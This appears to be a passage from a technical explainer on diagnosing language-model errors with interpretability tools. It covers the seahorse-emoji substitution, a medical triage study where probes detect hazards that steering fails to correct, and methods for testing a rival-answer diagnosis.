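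In the early layers, the lens showed unrelated fragments. At layer 52, it showed "sea", "horse" and "horse" at the three positions. By about layer 72, pieces of the words for the animal appeared with pieces of the code that begins an emoji, but the model then output a fish emoji.

As a control, Vogel took the same reading for the fish emoji, which exists. At about layer 72, "fish" appeared together with the beginning of an emoji's code, and the model correctly printed the fish emoji. The late readings for both animals therefore combined the animal with a signal for "emoji". Vogel concluded that the model prepares a seahorse emoji as it does any other, and fails only when it has to turn that combination into a token.

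The comparison is suggestive, but "seahorse" was already in the text, so some of the "sea" and "horse" in the reading could come from models' general tendency to favour words that have already appeared. The control doesn't rule this out, because "fish" was in the text too. A stricter comparison would describe the animal without naming it, for example as the fish whose males carry the young.

Vogel also read the activations without changing them, so the analysis doesn't test cause. One Hacker News commenter wrote that putting "horse" and an emoji signal into the middle layers would produce a horse emoji, but reported no experiment. A researcher could test the explanation by replacing the seahorse component with a fish component in those layers. If Vogel is right, the model should print a fish emoji and not correct itself while the replacement stays in place.

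Vogel examined the internals of only one model, Llama. GPT-5 and Claude output similar wrong emoji, but their weights are not public, so the explanation extends to them only by analogy.

### The nearest token in a small example

A token's logit is the dot product of the final vector with the token's vector. Some token always has the highest logit, even if none is a good match.

Combining concepts by adding vectors works well when a token exists for the result. Calvin University's *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model* starts with the vector for "small" and adds the difference between "biggest" and "big". The token whose vector has the highest dot product with the sum is "smallest". Science Surf's *Is there a seahorse emoji?* includes a passage, credited to Brian Huang, that describes the target for the seahorse the same way, as "seahorse" plus "emoji".

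Suppose vectors have only three components, for sea animal, horse and emoji, and the model's target for a seahorse emoji is (2, 1.5, 3). These numbers are invented.

| Token | Token vector | Dot product with the target |
|---|---|---|
| Fish emoji | (1, 0, 1) | 2 + 0 + 3 = 5 |
| Horse emoji | (0, 1, 1) | 0 + 1.5 + 3 = 4.5 |
| The word "horse" | (0, 1, 0) | 0 + 1.5 + 0 = 1.5 |

If these were the only tokens, the softmax function would give the fish emoji a probability of about 61%, the horse emoji 37% and the word 2%. A model that samples from these probabilities would print a horse in more than a third of its attempts, which fits the variety of animals in the transcripts.

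If a seahorse emoji existed with the vector (1, 1, 1), its logit would be 2 + 1.5 + 3 = 6.5, and it would be about 4.5 times as probable as the fish emoji. The earlier layers would not have to change. For an ordinary fish emoji, the target might be (2, 0, 3). The fish emoji's logit would then be 5 and the horse emoji's would be 3, making the fish about 7.4 times as probable.

The example gives each emoji a single token, but a model like Llama may use several. Computers store the tropical fish emoji as four bytes, F0 9F 90 A0 in hexadecimal. The horse face emoji is F0 9F 90 B4, so the two differ only in the last byte. When a model writes an emoji in three tokens, the third token determines which of these two animals appears.

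That last byte also occurs in many unrelated characters, so its token vector can't simply mean "fish". The layers before the output step have to convert the concept of the animal into a byte. The substitution may happen during this conversion rather than in the final multiplication, where Vogel's explanation places it. Applying the logit lens at the third position across the last few layers could show when the byte for the fish becomes the top prediction.

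### Two separate errors

The model makes one error when it says that a seahorse emoji exists and another when it prints a different emoji in its place. The first can occur without the second. When Vogel asked several models for a one-word answer on whether the emoji exists, they consistently said yes. In one of the polls in Opper's *Is there a seahorse emoji*, GPT-5 gave the emoji's code as U+1F99F, which is the code for the mosquito, and printed no substitute.

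Vogel, as quoted on duncan.dev, suggested two sources for the first error. Many people wrongly remember a seahorse emoji, and their comments are in the training data. Models may also infer that the emoji exists because Unicode includes so many other sea animals. Neither idea has been tested directly. In the second case, the error would be associative in the ordinary sense, since "seahorse" resembles the names of animals for which "yes" is correct. One could test this by weakening concepts like "octopus" and "crab" and checking whether the logit difference between "No" and "Yes" shifts towards "No".

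False claims of existence are common in other areas too. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about invented concepts. They went wrong in 33.4% of cases when asked what the concept meant, but in only 16.2% when asked whether it existed. Asking what a concept means presupposes that it exists, much as "send me the seahorse emoji" presupposes that there is one. Rates for individual models ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3. Models that often declined to explain invented concepts also tended to decline more often on real ones, so a correct "no" can come from general caution.

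Printing a fish emoji for a seahorse differs from answering "Sydney" instead of "Canberra" because there is no correct emoji the model could have printed. Removing the fish's direction would probably make the model print a horse, and removing the horse's direction as well would make it print something else. The correct response is to say that the emoji doesn't exist, so a repair has to act before the model starts to print one.

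The second error also depends on the concept, not on emoji in general. In one of the Lemmy transcripts, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model printed the horse emoji correctly when asked, but printed a parrot for the seahorse. A Hacker News commenter got a similar substitution from GPT-5 for an igloo, another missing emoji. The model said the igloo emoji existed and printed a house followed by ice. It then stopped, perhaps because the pair represented an igloo well enough.

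### Why the correction comes afterwards

Before the model outputs a token, its activation for a seahorse emoji looks much like its activation for an emoji that exists. No layer follows the output step to compare the chosen token with the intended emoji. The model processes the chosen token only on its next pass, when that token becomes part of its input. It can then recognise a fish emoji as it would in a user's message, and its layers can use the mismatch with "seahorse".

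When an emoji takes three tokens, the first two do little to identify the animal, because many animal emojis start with the same two. The mismatch is clear only once the emoji is complete. For example, in another of Opper's polls, Claude Opus 4.5 said that the seahorse emoji existed, printed a squid, identified it as a squid and then concluded that there was probably no seahorse emoji.

The printed emoji is evidence against the model's first answer, that a seahorse emoji exists, but the model may treat it as a slip and try again. That answer is still in the text, which makes another attempt a natural continuation. The rejected animals are also in the text, which may explain why the next attempt often produces a different animal.

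The 2026 paper *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* identified a direction in the activations that may be relevant to the "Wait, no" in these answers. The logit lens maps this direction to words like "Wait" and "Nope". The more the researchers strengthened it, the more errors the models detected in two sets of flawed solutions. The tests didn't involve emoji, and a stronger tendency to reject errors would not by itself enable a model to recognize that there is no seahorse emoji; it could just as well lead to more attempts.

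Vogel speculated that reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own answers, helps with this problem. A model trained only to predict human-written text gets no feedback on what its own output step does to a combination like "seahorse" plus "emoji". Training on its own answers could teach it which combinations fail.

A model that writes out its reasoning before answering has another chance to catch the error, since it can read a failed attempt before the user sees the answer. This doesn't always help. In a sample on seahorse-bench, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b repeatedly proposed a dolphin in its reasoning, rejected it and proposed it again. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 answered correctly in the Opper poll where GPT-5 named the mosquito's code. It listed the sea animals that do have emoji and noted that the seahorse was not among them.

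### Models of 2026

Most of the newer models in Opper's polls answered correctly. In one poll, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4 answered that there was no seahorse emoji, while Grok 4.20 answered that there was and gave an invented code. In another, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5 answered correctly, but the older GPT-5 did not. In a poll that also asked for the emoji itself, all the models, including GPT-5, answered correctly. These are single answers, and GPT-5's inconsistency shows that a single answer is weak evidence. The polls also leave out the strongest models released later in the year.

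A correct answer may draw on what has since been written about this particular emoji. When heise asked Gemini in 2025, the model already had information about the online discussions and the false memory behind them. Perplexity's Sonar Pro, which searches the web, answered no in a 2026 poll, citing the reference site Emojipedia. Neither answer shows what the model would output if it tried to print a nonexistent emoji that it treated as real. Missing emoji that have attracted less attention, such as the igloo, would make a better test.

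## Missed medical hazards: when locating an error does not correct it

Finding the source of an error has sometimes been enough to correct it. Removing a false name from a model's activations restored some answers, and strengthening a few reliable attention heads corrected nearly all the bracket errors. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to use what they located inside a model to correct its errors in medical triage, and mostly failed.

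The study gave models a message or note about a patient and asked whether it described a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction. When a model misses a hazard that a probe can detect in its activations, it has failed to use information it contains. This is not clearly an associative error, because the researchers identified no rival candidate that outweighed the warning. The study is relevant to associative errors because it measures how often a good reading of a model's activations leads to a correction.

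### The probe and the model's own answers

The researchers used 400 short cases, of which physicians had judged 144 hazardous and 256 benign. Their main model was Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, an open model with 28 layers. It wrote a free-text assessment of each case, and a program searched the text for phrases such as "call 911" and "call your doctor". By this count, the model caught 65 of the hazards (45.1%) and raised a false alarm in 40 of the benign cases.

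The researchers also trained a probe at each layer to separate hazardous from benign cases. The best one, at layer 23, had an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 98.2%. This is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen hazardous case higher than a randomly chosen benign one, and guessing would give 50%. For example, if two hazardous cases score 0.9 and 0.4 and two benign ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the hazardous case scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 75%.

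Basu and colleagues report a gap of 53 percentage points by subtracting 45.1%, the share of hazards the model caught, from an AUROC of 98.2%. But an AUROC also reflects how benign cases are handled, which the 45.1% leaves out. For yes-or-no answers, the AUROC is the average of the share of hazards caught and the share of benign cases correctly passed, which here is (45.1% + 84.4%) / 2 ≈ 64.8%. The gap between the two AUROCs is about 33 points.

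Part of that gap arises because the program that searched the answers missed warnings in the third person, such as advice to contact "the patient's healthcare provider". A refined version found that the model had caught 72.9% of the hazards, which lowers the misses from 79 to 39. The main intervention results use the original count, so about half of the errors the interventions were meant to correct may not have been errors.

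### Four attempts at correction

For concept steering, the researchers used another model, Steerling-8B, which passes its computation through a layer of 33,732 named concepts whose strengths a user can overwrite. They chose 20 concepts associated with each type of hazard and set them to various strengths. Oddly, switching the concepts off worked best.

The other three interventions used Qwen. One relied on a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of features from a large dictionary. At layer 14, the activity of 3,695 features was significantly associated with hazards. The researchers set the top 20 features to their average values in detected hazards, then to twice those values, and no answer changed.

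They also used the logit lens at the end of the prompt to look for words such as "911" and "emergency". In the last layer, these words had an average rank of 13,380 for detected hazards and 16,370 for missed ones, out of 152,064 tokens. Detected and missed hazards differed most clearly at layer 22, so the researchers intervened there. They subtracted the average activation for missed hazards from the average for detected ones, scaled the result to length 1, and added it to the model's activations at several strengths. They call this activation patching, although they did not copy an activation from another run.

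The fourth intervention added a "truthfulness" direction, which the researchers computed by the same subtraction at layer 23. It therefore nearly repeats the patching experiment, one layer later.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts switched off (Steerling) | 17 of 85 (20%) | 25 of 47 (53%) |
| Random concepts switched off (Steerling) | 26 of 85 (31%) | 29 of 47 (62%) |
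| Autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Patching, strength 1 | 6 of 79 (8%) | 6 of 65 (9%) |
| Patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 (20%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |
| Truthfulness direction, strength 1 | 5 of 79 (6%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |
| Truthfulness direction, strength 10 | 19 of 79 (24%) | 4 of 65 (6%) |
| Random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 (9%) | 7 of 65 (11%) |
| Random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 (4%) | 9 of 65 (14%) |

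At its strongest, the truthfulness direction raised the number of detected hazards from 65 to 80. The random direction did harm at strength 5, so the choice of direction probably mattered, but the researchers ran no random control at strength 10. They also computed the truthfulness direction from the same hazards they tested it on, so the gain could be smaller on new cases. More importantly, the reported results cover only hazards. A push that made the model warn about everything would detect every hazard, so the gain is hard to judge without a count of false alarms.

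The concept results look like the effect of asking Steerling again. After the researchers switched off random concepts, it detected 31% of the hazards it had previously missed and 38% of those it had previously detected, so its new answers depended little on its old ones.

The logit-lens result is weak evidence of whether the model had recognised a hazard. The lens ranks only candidates for the next word, and an assessment need not begin with "911" or "emergency". These words ranked low even when the model went on to give a warning. The J-lens would suit this task better because it takes effects on later words into account.

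### Whether the model uses what the probe reads

One explanation for the failures is that the probe picks up information the model doesn't use in its answers. The data give good reason to suspect this. The probe's AUROC was already 96.4% at the first layer, before most of the model's processing. The two kinds of case also came mainly from different sources. A single physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 benign ones were real messages. A probe that recognised only the source would catch 91.7% of the hazards and correctly pass 73.4% of the benign cases, for an AUROC of about 83%. Writing style could therefore account for much of the probe's success, and for many of the 3,695 features. Separate scores for each source would help settle this, but the paper reports only the combined figure.

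The study also never steered with the probe's direction, which separates hazardous from benign cases. The truthfulness direction separates detected from missed hazards, and its cosine similarity with the probe's direction was only 0.50. So the results do not show what strengthening the hazard signal itself would do.

Even a signal that the model uses may respond poorly to a push along the probe's direction. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, explain why. If Δμ is the difference between the averages of two groups and Σ describes the variation within them, the best linear probe (under standard assumptions) points along

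Σ⁻¹Δμ

Dividing by the variance gives little weight to components that vary widely within a group. Suppose the averages differ by 2 in one component and by 1 in another, and the variances are 4 and 0.25. The probe then points along (2/4, 1/0.25) = (0.5, 4), almost entirely along the second component, although the groups differ more in the first. In three models, the best probe for truthfulness shifted the preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as the difference of averages, Δμ, did with the same side effect on unrelated text. A high AUROC is therefore a poor guide to how well steering will work. This problem does not explain the medical study's weak results, because that study used a difference of averages.

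### Layer and strength

A poor choice of layer could also explain the failures. The probes could not guide that choice because their AUROC was above 95% at every layer. Intervening at layer 14 changed nothing, while interventions at layers 22 and 23 had some effect. The methods also differed, however, so the difference in results may not be due to the layer.

It is surprising that nothing changed at layer 14. The method replaced the activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction, and an imperfect reconstruction would normally alter at least a few answers. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated. A technical fault is also possible, since the paper describes no check that the intervention took effect.

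The data more clearly support the explanation that the pushes were too weak. The truthfulness direction's net gain rose from 0 cases at strength 1 to 10 at strength 5 and 15 at strength 10, the highest strength tested. The paper does not give the length of the activations, so it is unclear how large the pushes were relative to them. Position may also matter, because the probe averaged over every token in the prompt, while the pushes acted only on the last token.

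### Errors spread over many components

Basu and colleagues suggest that the decision to warn depends on several factors that a single direction cannot capture. This explanation fits the 76% of misses that remained after the strongest push, but the study did not test it because each intervention changed only one layer.

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) tested 29 steering settings on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, including some that changed three or five layers at once or used up to five directions. The study used 1,273 medical exam questions and focused on errors on questions that the model usually answered correctly but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning. None of the settings reliably improved accuracy. Steering did make the model refuse requests in a control test, so the code worked.

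Liu proposes that the error signal shares directions with the computation the model needs to answer. Removing the signal lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions changed it by 0.3 points on average. A small network trained to edit the activation, which can make a different change in each case, corrected 140 wrong answers and made 104 correct ones wrong, a gain of 2.8 points. This suggests that part of the difficulty comes from applying the same change to every case. However, the probe for these errors was weak, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two groups) of 62.3%, so the study provides less evidence about signals that a probe can detect almost perfectly.

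### A misplaced threshold

A model can also carry the correct information all the way to its output scores and still always give the same answer. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, illustrate this with a label Z that is either 0 or 1 and two answers with the scores

(0, Z − 2)

The second score is −2 or −1, so the first answer always wins, although the second score reveals Z exactly.

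*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) reports that Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, answered "yes" to all 1,200 questions about whether a conclusion followed from its premises, although in half of them it did not. A probe distinguished valid from invalid arguments with an AUROC of 96.4%, but the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits already did so with 88.7%. The model favoured "yes" too strongly, and subtracting one constant from the logit difference raised accuracy from 50% to 81% on forms of argument not used to set the constant.

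The triage model could be biased towards reassurance, since it missed many hazards but raised relatively few false alarms. Researchers could test this by sampling each assessment many times and checking whether hazards produce warnings more often than benign cases do, even where reassurance is the usual answer.

### Questions that have no answer

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows a similar gap on unanswerable questions. In a 2026 experiment with 3,369 questions from the SelfAware dataset, a probe at layer 15 separated answerable from unanswerable questions with 97.4% balanced accuracy. But the model declined to answer only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions and 27.4% of the answerable ones, so whether it abstained hardly depended on whether a question had an answer.

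The source of the questions is again a problem, because the answerable ones came from existing quiz datasets, while many of the others were subjective, hypothetical or about the future. A probe could tell them apart by subject and wording. Discussing a subjective question is also not necessarily a mistake. Finally, the experiment did not change anything inside the model, so it cannot show whether the model uses the information the probe detects.

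Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested this for a related signal that marks whether a model has information about the person, film or place in a question. In Gemma 2 2B, pushing a feature for unknown names far beyond its normal range raised abstention from 33% to 79%. Setting it to a high value that occurs naturally raised abstention by only 1.5 percentage points. A strong push can therefore work through effects that play no part in the model's ordinary computation, which may also explain the gain at strength 10 in the medical study.

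When Che and Li copied the value of a direction at layer 15 of Llama from questions about unknown names into matched questions about known ones, they reproduced 89% of the normal difference in abstention. The reverse copy removed only 7% of that difference. The direction can therefore produce abstention, but the model hardly depends on it at that layer to abstain, perhaps because other components carry the same information.

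### Corrections that worked on new cases

*Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) cites the medical study and reports a more positive result on a simpler task. The prompt paired six nouns with six one-word tasks, followed by 256 tokens of distracting text and a question about which task belonged to one of the nouns. The pairs were new each time, so the model could not rely on stored facts. When a probe's answer differed from the model's, the researchers pushed the activation from the model's answer towards the probe's, by half the activation's length. They trained the probe on labelled examples but used no correct answers from the test cases.

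Accuracy rose in all eight models, by 16.8 points on average. The table shows four of these models. The last three columns give the share of errors repaired by a push towards the probe's answer, a push towards the correct answer and a push in a random direction.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Probe's answer | Correct answer | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32.3% | 75.2% | 67% | 94% | 8% |
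| OLMo-2-7B | 48.7% | 76.0% | 63% | 96% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0% | 47.2% | 29% | 54% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 24.7% | 28.7% | 10% | 18% | 2% |

In DeepSeek-Coder, even a push towards the correct answer repaired only 18% of the errors, so the chosen layer had little control over the output. In Qwen2.5-7B, the base version of the triage model, it repaired 54%. A poor choice of layer can therefore limit a correction even when the diagnosis is right. The method also made some correct answers wrong, with the models keeping between 64% and 97% of the answers they had previously got right.

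An inaccurate probe can limit repair just as much. Ravulapalli and Chadha repeated the repair on versions of Pythia-1.4B saved during training. At step 8,000, a push towards the correct answer repaired 239 of 298 errors, but a push towards the probe's answer repaired only 56. The two pushes are identical whenever the probe is right, so the difference comes entirely from cases where it was wrong. By the end of training, the push towards the correct answer repaired 241 of 271 errors, and the push towards the probe's answer repaired 174.

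This task is much easier to correct than triage. Each answer is a single word from a short list, so the researchers could steer the model from one particular candidate toward another. A triage assessment is many words long and has no single alternative to steer toward, and the medical study used the same steering direction for every case.

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) reports some success with free-text answers. A probe in Gemma 2 2B perfectly separated invented from real names, but the model often made up answers about the invented ones. The researchers combined a direction for detecting invented names with one for words that begin a refusal. On new questions, this raised refusals from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for less obvious ones. The model wrongly refused one of 55 questions about real things. The researchers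 did not test the detection direction alone on these questions, so it is unclear how much combining the two helped.

### Withholding an answer instead of correcting it

A refusal requires only a sign that something is wrong, but a correction also requires the right answer. Sadeghi and Becker measured the difference by steering three models towards "unknown" on factual questions. Abstentions rose by 18 to 44 points on errors that the models rarely repeated when asked again, but by only 2 to 5 points on errors they repeated consistently. When a model had answered a question correctly in at least one of five other attempts, steering corrected only 3–11% of the errors, about as many as a random push did (6–9%).

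Basu and colleagues suggest using their probe as a separate monitor that passes suspicious cases to a person. Liu found some benefit in a similar approach, even though steering had failed. A probe for correctness had an AUROC of only 61.0% on new exam questions, but withholding the 40% of answers it rated lowest raised accuracy on the rest by 5.5 points, to 72.3%. Taking the majority of ten sampled answers did slightly better, at 72.7%, and answered every question, but required ten times as much computation.

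## How to test a diagnosis, and how it can be wrong

The triage study never named a rival, and the diagnosis of an associative error has to start with one. The methods from the earlier cases combine into a procedure:

1. Choose a token for the correct answer and one for the rival. They must be the first tokens on which the two answers differ.
2. Track their logit difference through the layers, preferably with two lenses.
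3. Find the layer from which the rival keeps its lead.
4. Remove the rival's direction around that layer, or swap it for the correct candidate's, and measure the final logit difference again.
5. Push the activation equally far in random directions, and remove the directions of other candidates of the same kind.
6. Repeat the test on new wordings, with the layer and strength already fixed.
7. Apply the same change to questions the model answers correctly, and count how many answers survive.

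### An invented case

Suppose a 32-layer model completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney". The lens gives a logit difference of +0.5 at layer 16, +0.3 at layer 18, −0.6 at layer 20, −1.4 at layer 24 and −1.0 at the output. Sydney takes the lead between layers 18 and 20. The signs are easier to compare across layers than the sizes, because a lens fits some layers better than others.

The researcher then intervenes at layer 20 and reads the final logits.

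| Change at layer 20 (invented numbers) | Canberra | Sydney | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0 | 10.0 | −1.0 |
| Sydney direction removed | 9.4 | 8.6 | +0.8 |
| Melbourne direction removed | 9.0 | 9.9 | −0.9 |
| Random push of the same size (largest effect in 20 tries) | 9.1 | 9.8 | −0.7 |

Removing the Sydney direction changes the difference between the Sydney and Canberra logits by 1.8 and changes the answer to "Canberra". No random push changes the difference by more than 0.3, so the Sydney direction contributed to the error. But 1.4 of the 1.8 comes from the fall in Sydney's logit, and barring the word from the output would also have changed the answer. Only the rise in Canberra's logit, from 9.0 to 9.4, suggests that the Sydney direction had been lowering Canberra's logit.

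The model answers 24 of 40 new wordings incorrectly. The same removal corrects 15 of those answers and spoils one of the 16 correct ones. It also spoils most answers to questions like "What is Australia's largest city?", where Sydney is correct. This means the removal can't serve as a general repair, but it doesn't count against the diagnosis.

### Wrong candidates on the way to correct answers

Suppose that Sydney led at layer 20 in 22 of the 24 wrong answers, but also in ten of the 16 correct ones. If 10% of the model's answers to such questions are wrong in ordinary use, the wrong city would lead at that layer in about 92 of the 100 wrong answers and 562 of the 900 correct answers to 1,000 questions. If an alarm based on this middle layer flagged all of these answers, only about 14% of them would be wrong.

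Deng (2026), in *Wrong Before Right*, studied this pattern in 17 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and called it the wrong-dip. The main test used 278 pairs of short texts that differ only in an element that reverses the answer, such as a negation. "Visitors may enter" and "Visitors may not enter", each followed by a question about whether entry is allowed, would be a pair of this kind. At each layer ℓ, Deng computed the logit difference between the two possible answers in each text and subtracted one from the other:

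D(ℓ) = [logit(yes) − logit(no)] in the first text − [logit(yes) − logit(no)] in the second text

If a model favours "yes" by 2 whatever the text, the 2 appears in both terms and cancels. The wrong-dip is the furthest D moves to the side opposite its final value, measured between 25% and 90% of the model's depth. The models answered at least 97% of the pairs correctly, so that side nearly always corresponded to the wrong answer. Noise can inflate the wrong-dip because it is the most extreme value across many layers.

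Deng tested whether the middle layers really favoured the wrong answer by transplanting their activations into a neutral prompt and letting the model continue. The activations pushed the model towards the wrong token, which is better evidence than a lens reading. The result also suggests that the later correction may depend on the original text, which the neutral prompt lacks.

The test also revealed a large error in the logit lens. For Llama-3-8B, the lens showed a dip of 0.72, while the transplant showed a dip of only 0.023. Lens readings from one model family are therefore an unreliable standard for another.

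The table shows how the causal dip changed when developers turned a base model into one that follows instructions.

| Model | Change in causal dip | Statistically clear? |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +0.007 | No |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.013 | No |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.140 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.138 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +0.169 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +0.182 | Yes |
| Mistral-7B | +0.058 | Yes |
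| Llama-3-8B | −0.028 | Yes |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.031 | No |

Deng attributes the differences to the developers' training recipes, but the base model seems to matter too. When Deng fine-tuned two base models on correct answers alone, the causal dip rose from 0.129 to 0.360 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but fell from 0.049 to 0.021 in Llama-3-8B. The Qwen model then answered every test question correctly, so answers can improve even as the pull towards the wrong answer midway through the model gets stronger.

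In another experiment, Deng scaled down what the last 15% of layers add to the residual stream. Setting their contribution to zero lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B only from 98% to 95%. Most of the answers that changed had deep dips. In the third of items with the deepest dips, 11.0% of answers changed, while none changed in the third with the shallowest. Some correct answers therefore depend on a late correction. But most answers with deep dips did not change, which suggests that the model had usually recovered before those layers.

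A correct intermediate answer can also become wrong in later layers. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave 11 models up to 40 labelled examples before asking them to classify a new text. When the labels were wrong, accuracy was higher in the middle layers than at the output. In GPT-J, leaving out everything after layer 16 raised average accuracy over 14 datasets from 37.4% to 47.7%.

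They searched for the cause using much of the procedure above. Using only an artificial dataset, they picked five attention heads that attended to the wrong labels of similar examples. These heads raised the logit of the wrong label by 6.5 more than that of the correct one; for sets of five random heads, the difference averaged −0.04. On the 14 real datasets, removing the chosen heads closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between prompts with wrong and correct labels. Removing them hardly affected accuracy when the labels were correct, and removing five random heads had little effect.

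Some results differ from the average. On a hate-speech dataset with half the labels wrong, removing the chosen heads widened the gap by 5%, while removing random ones narrowed it by 7%. Halawi and colleagues also caution that setting a head's output to zero can put the model in a state it never normally enters, which may lower accuracy for unrelated reasons.

To explain an error, a researcher has to find where the wrong answer gains a lead over the correct one that later layers don't reverse, and compare that point with similar questions the model gets right.

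### What a lens leaves out

The tokens chosen in the first step can determine what the researcher sees. Deng also tested 96 pairs of everyday scenarios with answers labelled A and B. The dips were about five times as large when measured on the full wording of the answers as on the letters. Part of the difference may come from adding up scores over several tokens, but a researcher who tracked only "A" and "B" could have missed much of the competition.

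Lenses also break up concepts that take several tokens to express. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, more abstract concepts may be spread over many tokens, and some readings make no sense to the researchers.

Even a clear reading only gives a list, such as "spider", "legs" and "eight", without showing how the model relates the items. A list with "Sydney", "Canberra" and "capital" would fit both a model that takes Sydney for the capital and one that has just ruled Sydney out. Intervening to remove "Sydney" can help distinguish these cases, because it should affect the answer less in the second.

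Such relations matter for errors. In a second set of pairs, Deng kept the same people and actions but swapped who did what to whom, so a list of the people involved would look much the same for both members of a pair. In the 7B Qwen model, the causal dip was 0.47 on these pairs, compared with 0.16 on the negations. In Llama-3-8B, it was 0.29 compared with 0.05.

The J-lens also misses some information that the model uses automatically. For example, the number of characters in a line can influence where the model breaks it without appearing in the lens. A well-practised association, like the one between Australia and Sydney, might work the same way. A rival's absence from the lens is therefore weak evidence that it played no part.

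### Components that compensate for one another

Removing a component reveals its importance only if the rest of the model works as before, and *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that it often doesn't. When researchers disabled one attention layer in DeepMind's language model Chinchilla 7B, another attention layer had a larger effect than before and made up for part of the loss. This makes it unclear whether to call an answer the work of the component that produces it in the intact model or of the one that takes over.

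One source of compensation is the final rescaling, which brings every vector to a standard length before the output step. If removing a head shortens the vector, the rescaling enlarges what remains. Suppose a head contributes 2 to a logit difference of 6, and removing it shortens the vector from 10 to 8. The remaining 4 becomes 4 × 10/8 = 5, so the difference falls by 1 instead of 2. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) confirmed the effect for a head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M, where only the rescaling could compensate.

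Rescaling could also explain the rise in Canberra's logit in the invented case. If the final vector became about 4% shorter, every logit would grow by about 4%, which would take Canberra's from 9.0 to 9.4. The random pushes don't control for this, because a push in a random direction usually lengthens a vector slightly. A better check is whether the logits of unrelated tokens also grow by about 4%.

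Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue instead, in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, that the compensating components were already counteracting the removed one, and that removing it only stops them from doing so. They studied four models that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried between 53% and 57% of the effect on the verdict. They used a parameter, λ, to vary this signal instead of only removing it. At λ = 1 the signal is normal, at 0 it no longer distinguishes true from false, and at −1 it has the value it would have for the opposite statement.

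They then measured how much other directions, most of them in later layers, contributed to the verdict. Between λ = −1 and λ = 1, the contributions of 68 of the 81 directions that the main signal could reach followed a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the main signal, and γ is how strongly the direction responds to that signal. Of the 68 directions, 52 had a negative γ, meaning they counteracted the signal, and the other 16 reinforced it.

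Suppose a counterweight contributes 1 on its own and has a γ of −3, and the main neuron contributes 5. In the intact model, the counterweight contributes 1 − 3 = −2, so the total is 3. With the main signal set to 0, the counterweight contributes 1, and the total is 1. The removal therefore lowers the total by only 2, although the neuron contributed 5. The counterweight follows the same formula in both cases, even though it seems to have compensated for the removal.

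The lines also predicted the contributions at strengths Ahmad and colleagues had not used to fit them, explaining 65–91% of the variation, depending on the model. This is good evidence against a backup that switches on only after damage, at least on this task. Rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. Because the researchers selected directions associated with words for truth or falsity, counterweights may be less common elsewhere.

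The λ scale also explains why two ways of removing the same signal can give different results. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 for a true statement and 1 for the matching false one. Setting it to the midpoint, 2.5, removes the distinction, but setting it to 0 moves it past the value for the false statement, to λ ≈ −1.7, which pushes the model towards the wrong verdict.

If removing "Sydney" changes little, another part of the model may be offsetting the effect. Removing "Sydney" gradually and checking whether the logit difference changes steadily is more informative than removing it all at once.

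### Plausible explanations of untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it compared so many points in the brain that some matched by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem. Probes, attribution methods and even some causal methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The paper's remedy is to run the same analysis on B randomised copies of the network and compute

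p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the real network) / (B + 1)

In one test, probes used the activations of BERT, an older language model, to predict whether a film review was positive. They beat guessing at every layer, but never did significantly better than probes trained on 100 randomised copies of the model. In another test, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. The input vectors alone, before any layer had processed them, explained about 45% of the variation. By the last layers, probes on the trained model did clearly better than probes on copies with random layers, so the trained layers had added some geographical information.

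The same formula applies to the random pushes in the invented case. None of the 20 matched the effect of removing "Sydney", so p = 1/21, or about 0.048. But a researcher who ran this test at all 32 layers would expect about 1.5 layers (32 × 0.048) to pass by chance, even if "Sydney" mattered at none of them, so the researcher has to choose the layer before testing on new wordings.

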